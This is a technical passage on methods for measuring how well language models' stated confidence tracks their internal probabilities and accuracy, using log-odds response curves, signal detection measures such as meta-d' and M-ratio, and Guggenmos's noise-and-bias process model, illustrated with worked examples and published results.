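The thresholds t_k increase from each boundary to the next. Suppose b = 1, and the threshold is 1 at the boundary between 90 and 95 and 3 at the boundary between 95 and 100. At p = 0.90, the log odds are 2.20. The probability of a report above 90 is logistic(1.20) = 0.77, and the probability of a report of 100 is logistic(−0.80) = 0.31. The probability of a report of 95 is the difference, 0.46.

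| p | Reports of 90 | Reports of 95 | Reports of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 14% | 83% |

The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the fit doesn't use the numbers attached to the categories. The model can therefore reproduce a large share of 95s without assuming that 95 is as far from 90 as it is from 100. It can't reproduce a category whose share falls and then rises again as p increases. If a language model states 95 both when it is nearly certain and when it is guessing, but states 90 in between, no choice of thresholds will fit. Each additional category also adds a parameter. Llama 4 Maverick used 28 distinct values in Dai and Wang's tests, which would need 27 thresholds, so one would first merge the rare values with their neighbours.

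Some prompts specify the thresholds between confidence classes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* showed each model its earlier answer to a four-option question and asked it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A model that reported p faithfully would switch to "Almost certain" at p = 0.90. A model that followed the worked log-odds curve and then looked up the class for the resulting value would switch at p = 0.85. It would choose "Highly likely" for p between 0.43 and 0.85, and "Very good chance" for p between 0.16 and 0.43. If p is never below 0.25, it would never choose the other seven classes. Estimating a model's thresholds can therefore show whether it uses the ranges in its prompt, which its average confidence would not show.

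### A graded report mixed with a default

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes the nearly constant reports of small instruction-tuned models as a failure of readout, in which information inside the model doesn't reach the report. One way to model partial failure is to assume that the model reports a default, d, on a share w of occasions and a graded value, f(p), on the rest. The average report at each p is then

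mean c = w · d + (1 − w) · f(p)

Suppose the default is 95, the model uses it 70% of the time, and its other reports equal p.

| p | Log-odds curve | Mean under the mixture | Actual reports under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.743 | 0.740 | 70% are 95, 30% are 25 |
| 0.50 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 70% are 95, 30% are 50 |
| 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.935 | 70% are 95, 30% are 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.962 | 70% are 95, 30% are 99 |

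The mixture's averages are never more than about 0.02 from the log-odds curve, so a fit to averages within bands of p could easily favour the wrong one. The individual reports differ much more. At p = 0.50, they are all near 82 under the log-odds curve but either 95 or 50 under the mixture. A user could therefore discard the 95s under the mixture and trust the other reports exactly as stated, whereas every report under the log-odds curve needs correcting.

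Greedy decoding can hide the mixture of default and graded reports. If the model has a 70% chance of writing its default of 95 on every question, greedy decoding produces 95 every time, and the graded reports disappear. If features of the question determine whether the model uses its default, both kinds of report remain under greedy decoding. Sampling several reports for a fixed answer, or reading the probabilities of the digits, would distinguish these cases.

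*Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) reports such a test for food energy rather than confidence. Seven models estimated the energy in stated weights of 168 foods, and some models' estimates changed far too little with the weight. The models could have been switching between a computed value and a remembered one, or settling on a compromise between them. The researchers fitted both accounts to the token probabilities of the numerical answers, and the compromise account fitted better for all seven models. Depending on the model, only 0.6% to 7.1% of prompts had at least 15% of the probability near the computed value and at least another 15% near a remembered one. Whether stated confidence behaves the same way is unknown, but researchers could use the same method to test whether models switch between a default and a graded report or compromise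 between them.

### Response curves and recalibration

Recalibration also takes p as its input, often with the same formula, but its output is an estimate of accuracy. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) recalibrated confidence on three visual tasks with two possible answers. They converted the answer-logit difference into a confidence score with logistic(|difference| / T), chose the temperature T that gave the lowest ECE on one set of trials, and tested it on 2,000 others per task. On the log-odds scale, this is a straight line with a = 0 and b = 1/T. The score is the experimenters' estimate of how likely the model is to be right. The model never states this score, and c can't be inferred from it.

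In the earlier temperature scaling example, T = 2 mapped an internal probability of 0.90 to 0.75, because about 75% of such answers were correct. The example response curve maps the same 0.90 to 0.92, the confidence the model states. Recalibration requires an answer key, but measuring the response curve does not. Both mappings can be accurate, and together they show that the model's stated confidence is 17 points too high for these answers.

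Recalibrating p before fitting the response curve changes the fitted parameters. With two options and T = 2, scaling halves the log odds of p, so b must double from 0.4 to 0.8 to give the same stated confidence. The crossing point moves from 0.924 to 0.9994. The first fit suggests that the model compresses its internal probabilities heavily, and the second suggests only mild compression, although the stated confidences are the same in both. A value of b therefore means little without knowing which p was used.

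Results from Ni and colleagues show how much the two kinds of mapping can differ. They chose a threshold on the likelihood of Llama 2's answers so that "certain" and "uncertain" would match right and wrong answers as often as possible. This recalibration labelled 88% of the answers to the Google search questions uncertain, while the model itself marked 19% as uncertain. For ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 21%. A response curve would have to reproduce the rates from the models' own reports, 19% and 21%.

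Training a model to report its accuracy changes its stated confidence, c. *ConfTuner* (2025) takes the probabilities of all the confidence tokens, from 0 to 100, and trains the model to favour the one that best matches whether its answer was correct. After this training, the old response curve no longer applies, so the experimenter has to measure both c and the internal probability, p, again.

### The closest published fits

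Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, come close to a log-odds curve. They asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability for each candidate answer, showed them evidence such as a verifier's scores, and asked again. With q for the first probability, e for the weight of the evidence and q′ for the second probability, they fitted

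ln q′ = α(ln q + ln e) + constant

When there are two candidates, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant and leaves logit(q′) = α[logit(q) + ln(e₁/e₂)]. If the evidence favours neither candidate, this is a log-odds curve with a = 0 and b = α. The fits explained about 76% of the variation on average, over roughly 130,000 observations from 4,975 problems. Candidates for the same problem are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of observations. The result shows that straight lines in log odds can describe how models revise the probabilities they state. It doesn't show how a model gets from p to the first probability it states, because q and q′ are both stated probabilities in the main analysis.

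*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does start from internal probabilities. To measure how much the model's activations add to the prediction of stated confidence, it first predicts confidence with a linear regression on six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities. For a one-token answer, such a regression amounts to c = a + b · ln p. This response curve has a different shape from those above. Because 0.55/0.50 and 0.99/0.90 are both 1.1, it predicts the same rise in confidence when p goes from 0.50 to 0.55 as when p goes from 0.90 to 0.99. The worked log-odds curve predicts rises of 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. Variation in c that a straight line in ln p doesn't explain may therefore still depend on p.

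## Signal detection measures when the internal probability cannot be read

Fitting a response curve requires an internal probability (p) for every answer. With many closed models, an experimenter has only the answers, the confidence ratings and an answer key. These are enough to measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and how close that separation is to the best possible for a model of that accuracy. The usual method comes from signal detection theory, a part of psychophysics that separately measures how well an observer can tell two things apart and how much the observer favors one of the two answers.

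### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose a language model labels 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each review gives rise to a value x on a single scale, with higher values favouring "positive". The values for positive reviews follow a normal distribution with mean +d'/2, and those for negative reviews follow one with mean −d'/2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so d' is the distance between them in standard deviations. The model answers "positive" whenever x exceeds a criterion, θ. (Psychologists usually write the criterion as c, which here stands for stated confidence.)

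The experimenter can't see x but can count answers. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. If z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

θ = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose the model calls 841 of the 1,000 positive reviews and 159 of the 1,000 negative ones positive. Since z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.159) = −1, d' is 2 and the criterion θ is 0. A new prompt then makes the model less likely to answer "positive", and the two rates fall to 0.691 and 0.067. d' is still 2, but θ rises to 0.5, which lowers accuracy from 84% to 81%.

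### Adding confidence ratings

Confidence ratings require more criteria on the same scale. In the simplest case, the model reports high confidence when x is above an upper criterion or below a lower one, and low confidence in between. With d' = 2, θ = 0 and outer criteria at +1 and −1, half of the positive reviews have x above 1, so the model labels them correctly with high confidence. It labels another 34% correctly with low confidence, 14% incorrectly with low confidence, and 2% incorrectly with high confidence. The model therefore gives high confidence to 59% of its right answers (0.500 / 0.841) and 14% of its wrong ones (0.023 / 0.159).

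These two shares are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for confidence. Moving the outer criteria in to ±0.5 raises the rates to 82% and 42%, and moving the criteria out to ±1.5 lowers the rates to 37% and 4%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every position of the criteria gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC of the ratings.

That area depends on d' as well as on the ratings. When θ is 0, even an ideal observer, whose finely graded ratings exactly follow the distance of x from the criterion, can reach only the following values.

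| d' | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

If one model has an AUROC of 0.80 and another has 0.66, their ratings may still be equally good for what each model knows. Putting the two confidence rates into the formula for d' doesn't solve this problem, because the formula requires two normal distributions and the evidence behind right and wrong answers isn't distributed that way. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated the result for an ideal observer with a d' of 1 and got 0.40 with one ordinary-looking set of criteria and 0.95 with another.

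### Meta-d' and M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau's solution, meta-d', runs the ideal observer in reverse. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. Because meta-d' and d' have the same units, one can divide them:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

In this invented example, the model has a d' of 2 on the film reviews and rates its answers as follows.

| Answers | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
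|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 848 | 834 | 1,682 |
| Wrong | 59 | 259 | 318 |

The model gives high confidence to 50.4% of its right answers and 18.6% of its wrong ones. To find meta-d', we try different values of d' for the ideal observer. For each value, we set the outer criteria so that 50.4% of right answers get high confidence, then calculate the share of wrong answers that would also get it.

| d' of the ideal observer | Wrong answers with high confidence |
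|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9% |
| 1.4 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |

The ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d' of about 1.4, so the M-ratio is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.70. An observer that used all the evidence behind its choices would have given high confidence to half as many wrong answers.

For real data, which have more rating levels and asymmetric criteria, the software searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that make the observed counts most probable, while holding θ/d' at the value estimated from the choices. A Bayesian version returns a probability distribution for M-ratio, whose width shows how precise the estimate is.

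An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the choices allows. Lower values mean that some information was lost before the rating. Values above 1 are possible if the ratings draw on information that the choices did not use. Barrett and colleagues checked this mathematically with two modified versions of the standard model. Meta-d' fell below d' when the ratings used a weakened copy of the evidence and rose above d' when they used a strengthened one. In both cases, meta-d' changed only modestly as the criteria moved.

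### The assumptions behind the fit

The calculation assumes a choice between two alternatives, since x has only two directions. It also assumes normal distributions, usually with equal standard deviations. With a single division into high and low, the result depends heavily on these assumptions, because two observed shares aren't enough to check the shape of a whole curve.

The third assumption is that the choice and the rating both depend on the same noisy sample of x. A language model has no perceptual noise, so x can vary only between reviews. The equations can still be fitted to such data, but calling the result a loss of "evidence" interprets the observer in the equations more literally than the data justify.

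### Why M-ratio does not give the response curve

M-ratio measures how informative the ratings are, whatever numbers the model uses. Suppose one model states its internal probability exactly, and another follows the log-odds curve from the worked example. Where the first states 50, 90 and 99, the second states 82, 92 and 97. If each distinct number counts as its own rating level, the two models produce the same table of counts and therefore the same M-ratio, even though the second overstates p by 32 points at p = 0.50.

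Adding random scatter around a response curve lowers M-ratio but can leave the average report at each p unchanged. A model that reports p without error could also have a low M-ratio, if p itself poorly predicts whether the model's choices are right.

The fitted confidence criteria can be converted into points on the curve if we assume that the model's internal probability is the ideal observer's. For an ideal observer with θ = 0 and equally common alternatives, the log odds that the chosen answer is correct are d' times the distance of x from zero. With d' = 2, a criterion at x = 1 corresponds to p = logistic(2) = 0.88, so the model would switch to high confidence at that probability. Because the conversion assumes the value of p, it can't be used to test whether the real p is too high, too low or unrelated to the rating, which an experimenter with access to p would want to check.

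### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to stated confidence under conditions that suit it. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 items and the other two had 10,000 each, and each item had its own conversation.

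| Model | Task | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
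| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

Every M-ratio was clearly below 1, so all the models' ratings lost some information. The sentiment results show why it helps to account for d'. All three models had nearly the same d' on that task, but DeepSeek's ratings were less informative than the other two models'. GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, while its M-ratio hardly changed. Over the nine model-task combinations, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9.

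AUROC and M-ratio can rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

A model can have a respectable M-ratio and still give ratings that aren't useful. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral used essentially only two of the five rating levels. Its meta-d' of 0.86 for the missing "the" would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 if the ratings were finely graded, but its actual AUROC was 0.546 because so many answers had the same rating. Meta-d' allows for coarse ratings, but a user deciding which answers to check has only the ratings.

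Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would shift their choice criterion when a prompt described one of the two answers as risky. GPT-5 did in all three tasks. In the speech-or-writing task, its criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 when the first label was risky and 1.00 when the second was. At a d' of 2.3, the shift from −0.13 to −1.21 would raise the share of first-label items given the second label from 15% to 52%. The other models shifted their criteria less, and in a few cases not significantly. The warnings sometimes changed d' as well as the criterion. In the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's d' differed by up to 41% between risk conditions.

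### Unequal variances and temperature

When researchers can read token probabilities, they sometimes apply signal detection theory to those instead of to ratings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with open questions, which have no pair of alternatives. It treated correct and wrong answers as the two stimuli and used the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens as x. The models never stated their confidence, so the study concerns a measure of p.

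Three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 168,000 trials. Cacioli allowed the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to have different standard deviations. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for right answers. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, which suggests that log-probabilities vary more among right answers.

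The conclusion is less certain for the base model. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of standard deviations by fitting the distributions directly, and this ratio should match the slope if the distributions are normal. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, the slope and the fitted ratio were both 0.57 for Mistral, but they were 0.63 and 0.88 for Llama-3-Instruct, and 0.78 and 1.17 for the base model. The base model's fitted ratio implies that wrong answers vary more than correct ones, while its slope implies the opposite. The normal model evidently fits some of these distributions badly.

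Cacioli expected temperature to act like the payoffs in a psychology experiment, which shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. The criterion did shift, but AUROC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 from the lowest to the highest temperature, while accuracy fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base model on trivia. Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing which answer the model writes. A person who becomes more cautious still sees the same stimulus, but a model at a new temperature may be judged on a different answer.

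Part of the rise in AUROC may come from the analysis. Cacioli sorted log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and at low temperatures many answers fall into a few bins and count as ties. For Mistral at temperature 1, this method gave an AUROC of 0.713. A later analysis of the same data gave 0.861, and even dividing the answers into four equal groups gives 0.84.

A human check of 1,200 judgements also found that the scoring software had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong, often because the answers were wordy or the answer key lacked an accepted variant. Cacioli argues that this lowers sensitivity in every condition without affecting comparisons. That would hold if wordiness were the same across models and temperatures, but both can change how an answer is phrased.

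### Why Cacioli abandoned M-ratio

The later analysis, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), added Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and brought the total to 224,000 trials. Its first version used M-ratio, again with log-probability as the confidence signal. These were its main results for trivia at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
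| Gemma-2-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 (0.91–1.19) | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-Base | 42.8% | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 (0.95–1.15) | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3% | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 0.838 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 42.7% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 (0.77–0.94) | 0.861 |

Mistral ranked first by AUROC and last by M-ratio. Cacioli concluded that it was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones but the worst at monitoring itself.

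The current version, from July 2026, drops M-ratio because open questions don't involve a choice between two alternatives, which keeps the ratio near 1. The first version shows how this happens. Meta-d' needs a choice and a rating, and the analysis derived both from the log-probability. A value above the median counted as choosing "right" and one below it as choosing "wrong", while the distance from the median, in four steps, served as the rating. According to the published accuracies for each quarter of the scale, 82.7% of Mistral's right answers and 25.6% of its wrong ones were above the median. Putting those shares into the formula gives a d' of 1.60, which matches the table.

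The "choice" and the "rating" thus came from applying different thresholds to the same number. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, meta-d' must equal d', regardless of how good the model's self-knowledge is. The ratio meta-d'/d' can differ from 1 only because of chance and the shape of the distributions. Three of the four intervals include 1. Mistral's does not, and Mistral had the most unequal distributions in the earlier study.

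The same problem undermines the first version's advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio when a system withholds its less confident answers. As evidence, Cacioli noted that if each model kept only the more confident half of its answers, Gemma would be right on 77.4% of them and Mistral on 70.7%. But Gemma was much more accurate to begin with. Selecting by log-probability raised accuracy by 17 points for Gemma and 28 for Mistral, so Mistral's signal was more useful. Llama-3-Instruct, which had a lower M-ratio than Gemma, reached 79.7%.

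The second version also reported an inverse link with accuracy, which disappeared in the current version once Cacioli corrected a scorer that was biased by answer length.

### Measuring information instead

In place of M-ratio, Cacioli now uses meta-I₂ʳ, a measure from information theory. It belongs to a family that Dayan proposed in 2023 and that Servajean and Servajean mention as a "model-free" alternative to meta-d'. It starts with the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, which is the entropy of correctness, H(correct). It then asks what fraction of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the confidence:

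meta-I₂ʳ = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

In the film-review example, 84.1% of the answers are right, so the entropy H(correct) is 0.632 bits. Among the 907 high-confidence answers, 93.5% are right and the entropy is 0.347 bits. Among the 1,093 low-confidence answers, 76.3% are right and the entropy is 0.790 bits. The average of these two entropies, weighted by group size, is 0.589 bits. The confidence ratings therefore reduce the uncertainty by 0.043 bits, or 6.8%.

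This calculation doesn't assume normal distributions or require a pair of alternatives, so it suits open questions and applies equally well to log-probabilities and stated confidence. However, it doesn't show how a score compares with what was achievable. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 that gave high confidence to the same share of right answers would remove only 13% of the uncertainty, so a score of 6.8%, which looks very low on its own, is fairly good by comparison. The score also tends to rise with the number of informative rating levels, so results from a 5-point scale and a 100-point scale are not directly comparable. Like M-ratio, it stays the same if a model consistently replaces each number it reports with a different one, so it doesn't give the response curve either.

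### How far to trust an M-ratio

For tasks that do offer two alternatives, the broadest test of M-ratio comes from psychology. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets of human ratings. To check that the measures captured what they should, Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on a few right answers and raised it on a few wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. The measures differed much more in how they responded to factors that should not affect them.

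| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The two effects are in standard deviations, and the ideal value is zero. Agreement between days is an intraclass correlation from 400 trials per day, where 1 means that people kept the same scores. M-ratio removes most of the influence of task difficulty, but it slightly overcorrects and still rises when people use the upper part of the scale more. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) also found that M-ratio depended on task performance, though much less than the difference between meta-d' and d' did.

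The poor agreement between days matters for studies that compare people. It arises partly because people change from one day to the next, which doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights. AUROC and meta-d' may agree better between days only because d' itself is fairly stable.

The need for many trials does carry over. M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so when d' is close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio greatly. Rahnev advises aiming for a d' above 1, or about 69% accuracy. Very accurate models are also hard to measure, because meta-d' depends on the ratings of wrong answers and they give few of them. With a d' of 3.24 and a centred criterion, only about 5% of answers are wrong, which is why Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentiment items. Barrett and colleagues recommend using meta-d' only when all the hit and false-alarm rates, including those of the fitted ideal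 observer, lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

Even with 10,000 items, the 95% intervals for M-ratio in the GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral experiments extended 0.05 to 0.12 on either side of the estimate. Differences of a few hundredths on ordinary test sets, such as GPT-5.2's gain on Dai and Wang's 0–20 scale, are too small to interpret without such intervals.

No other measure in Rahnev's assessment clearly outperformed M-ratio. Rahnev sees good reason to report M-ratio together with meta-noise, which comes from a model of how random variation disturbs the confidence criteria. Overall confidence affects the two measures in opposite directions, so a difference that appears in both is unlikely to come from one language model simply giving higher confidence ratings.

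## Psychophysical models that separate noise from bias

M-ratio doesn't show why confidence ratings lose information, or whether they are too high or too low overall. A bias is a consistent shift, such as ten points added to every rating, and metacognitive noise is random variation around the right value. An experimenter who knows the size of a bias can subtract it, but can't remove the noise from a single report. Process models estimate noise and bias separately by describing each step from the stimulus to the report.

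### One trial in Guggenmos's model

Guggenmos's model of the tilted-patch task, which comes with a free software package called ReMeta, also works for other choices between two answers. The first step turns the stimulus, x, into an average decision value, y*:

y* = x + δ_s if |x| > ϑ_s, and y* = δ_s otherwise

Perceptual noise then moves the actual decision value, y, away from y*. In Guggenmos's model, this noise has standard deviation σ_s and follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a normal one. The person answers "clockwise" if y is at least zero, which happens with probability logistic(πy* / (√3 σ_s)).

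Confidence depends on the size of the decision value, |y|. The person reads out this evidence, possibly with a bias:

z = max(φ_m |y| + δ_m, 0)

A link function converts z into a rating, r:

r = λ_m tanh(πz / (2√3 σ_s)) + κ_m

The rating runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty, so on the probability scale c = (1 + r) / 2. The link function includes σ_s because someone with noisier perception should be less confident given the same evidence. The following values are invented.

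| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ_s | Perceptual bias towards one answer | 0.10 |
| ϑ_s | Threshold below which a stimulus has no effect | 0.20 |
| σ_s | Perceptual noise | 0.90 |
| φ_m | Multiplicative evidence bias | 0.80 |
| δ_m | Additive evidence bias | 0.10 |
| λ_m | Multiplicative confidence bias | 1 |
| κ_m | Additive confidence bias | 0 |
| σ_m | Metacognitive noise | 0 |

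Suppose x is 0.60, which is above the threshold. The average decision value is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, so the probability of answering "clockwise" is 0.80. On this trial, perceptual noise adds 0.20, making y = 0.90, so the person answers "clockwise". The readout is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.82. The link function turns this into r = 0.68, or a stated confidence of 84%. Without the two evidence biases, stated confidence would have been 86%.

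With λ_m = 1 and κ_m = 0, the link function is a familiar formula in another form. If p is the confidence of an observer without biases, then logit(p) = π|y| / (√3 σ_s), and

logit(c) = φ_m · logit(p) + πδ_m / (√3 σ_s)

as long as the readout stays above zero. This is the straight line in log odds, with φ_m as its slope and the last term as its intercept. With σ_s = 0.90, the response curve with a = 1.5 and b = 0.4 corresponds to φ_m = 0.40 and δ_m = 0.74.

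The other two biases give the curve shapes that a straight line in log odds can't reproduce. With λ_m = 0.9 and κ_m = 0, r never exceeds 0.9, so stated confidence never exceeds 95%. A low φ_m also reduces confidence, but strong enough evidence still brings it close to 100%.

Guggenmos's simulations also show why subtracting accuracy from average confidence is a poor measure of bias. When a patch isn't tilted, accuracy is 50%, but noise always pushes y a little to one side, and the observer treats the push as evidence. Average confidence is then 75%, even with no bias in the readout or report. This apparent overconfidence shrinks as the task gets easier, much like the hard–easy effect. A language model can show the same pattern if irrelevant details of a question push the answer-logit difference away from zero.

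### Noise at readout and noise at report

Metacognitive noise can enter before or after the link function. In the noisy-readout model, the person's reading of the evidence varies at random, and that reading fully determines the rating. In the noisy-report model, the reading is exact, but the same confidence can produce different ratings.

A single trial can't distinguish readout noise from report noise. In the example, a readout error of −0.12 would lower z from 0.82 to 0.70 and stated confidence from 84% to 80%, but a slightly misplaced cursor could lower stated confidence by the same amount. Comparing trials with weak and strong evidence can separate the two, because the link function is steep for weak evidence and nearly flat for strong evidence. Readout errors therefore have a larger effect on hard trials than on easy ones. With σ_s = 0.90 and no biases, a readout error of 0.20 in either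 direction gives r a range of 0.29 to 0.61 when z is 0.5, but only 0.95 to 0.98 when z is 2. Report noise has the same spread at every evidence strength, except where the ends of the scale limit it.

Readout noise can also reverse the sign of the evidence, so that someone who answered "clockwise" then reads the evidence as favouring "counterclockwise". If the scale has no way to report an error, the sensible rating is 0. A censored noise distribution represents this by counting all negative readings as 0. Guggenmos also offers truncated distributions, which exclude values outside the bounds, and distributions such as the lognormal that are never negative. He concedes it is unclear what natural process would produce a truncated distribution.

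The experimenter can't see y, so the fit has to consider every value it might have taken:

Noise at report: L(r) = ∫ f_m(r | r*(y)) f_s(y) dy

Here L is the likelihood of an observed rating r, r*(y) is the rating that the link function gives for a decision value y, f_s is the distribution of perceptual noise and f_m is the distribution of metacognitive noise. For noise at readout, one first works backwards from the rating to the evidence it implies:

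Z = (2√3 σ_s / π) · arctanh((r − κ_m) / λ_m)

and then uses f_m(Z | z(y)) in the integral. This inversion causes trouble with the reports that language models tend to give. With no confidence biases, a report of 100% implies infinite evidence. A step function, which would suit a model that uses only a few values, can't be inverted at all.

Unlike these two formulas, M-ratio takes into account whether the answer was correct, so it captures lapses of attention and accidental key presses that the process model misses.

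### Recovery tests and human data

To check that the fit can separate its parameters, Guggenmos simulated observers with known parameter values, each completing 500 trials. The simulations covered 1,215 combinations of settings for six parameters (σ_s, ϑ_s, δ_s, σ_m, φ_m and δ_m). A slope of 1 between true and fitted values means perfect recovery, and nearly all the slopes were close to 1.

The main failure occurred in the noisy-readout model when perceptual noise was low and metacognitive noise was high. The fit then underestimated φ_m and overestimated δ_m, so readout noise looked like bias. This error is a risk when applying the noisy-readout model to a language model, which has no perceptual noise.

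Parameter recovery was generally good in models with up to three bias parameters, although combining both confidence biases with an evidence bias caused trade-offs. Recovery largely failed in models with all four. Guggenmos recommends using one or two bias parameters.

The simulations also compared σ_m with M-ratio. When accuracy stayed at about 82%, the two correlated at −0.97 for report noise and −0.91 for readout noise. When accuracy varied, M-ratio changed even though the true metacognitive noise didn't, while the fitted σ_m stayed close to its true value over most of the range. As Guggenmos acknowledges, the simulated data came from the same model that was fitted to them, so these tests can't show how well the model performs if people compute confidence in some other way.

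The human test used Shekhar and Rahnev's tilted-patch data. Guggenmos left out the threshold ϑ_s because none of the stimuli were close to invisible. He then compared ten versions of the model, with two places for the noise and five noise distributions for each. The versions fitted about equally well, except those with censored distributions, and seven of the ten were the best fit for at least one person.

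The version that fit best on average used a truncated Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail, for report noise. Its σ_m correlated with M-ratio at −0.48, in the expected direction but much more weakly than in the simulations. The evidence biases correlated more strongly with overconfidence as usually measured, at 0.78 for δ_m with φ_m held constant and 0.64 for φ_m with δ_m held constant.

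One participant's results show what the separate parameters add. This person was right on 74% of trials, below the average of 78%, but had an M-ratio of 1.23 and a σ_m of 0.06, compared with averages of 0.88 and 0.10. The fitted δ_m was negative, so weak evidence produced no confidence, while a φ_m of 1.15 raised confidence when the evidence was strong. These two biases cancelled out in the participant's average confidence, which was 0.49 on the 0–1 scale, almost the same as the group's 0.48.

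In their published assessment of Guggenmos's preprint, the journal eLife's reviewers asked for more evidence to validate the architecture, because they thought its modularity might limit how far the proposed mechanisms generalise. One reviewer noted that the readout version fitted about half the participants better and the report version the other half, and doubted that such a flexible model could support general conclusions. Guggenmos replied that it is a framework from which researchers must choose a specific model, and added most of the recovery tests described above. In its evaluation of the revised paper, eLife dropped the reservation and called the framework and toolbox a valuable resource.

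The new tests partly answer the objection by showing that the software can usually tell readout noise from report noise if one of them produced the data. They don't show that either produced people's ratings, and the small differences in fit among the ten versions suggest that 2,800 trials per person were too few to decide. Guggenmos did not try fitting both kinds of noise together because he expected the estimates to be extremely noisy.

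### Noise that grows with the signal

In Shekhar and Rahnev's model, each confidence rating has its own threshold on the evidence scale, and noise makes each threshold vary from trial to trial. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* gives the equations, in which the distance between a confidence threshold and the decision criterion follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed).

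With a lognormal distribution, a threshold's standard deviation is proportional to its average distance from the criterion. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold with an average of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.31, and one with an average of 3 has a standard deviation of 0.92. Confidence is therefore noisiest where the evidence is strongest, whereas the ordered-threshold curve has the same noise at every threshold. One could test these two accounts on a language model by holding an answer fixed, sampling the model's confidence many times and checking whether the boundary between 95 and 100 is noisier, in log odds, than the one between 90 and 95.

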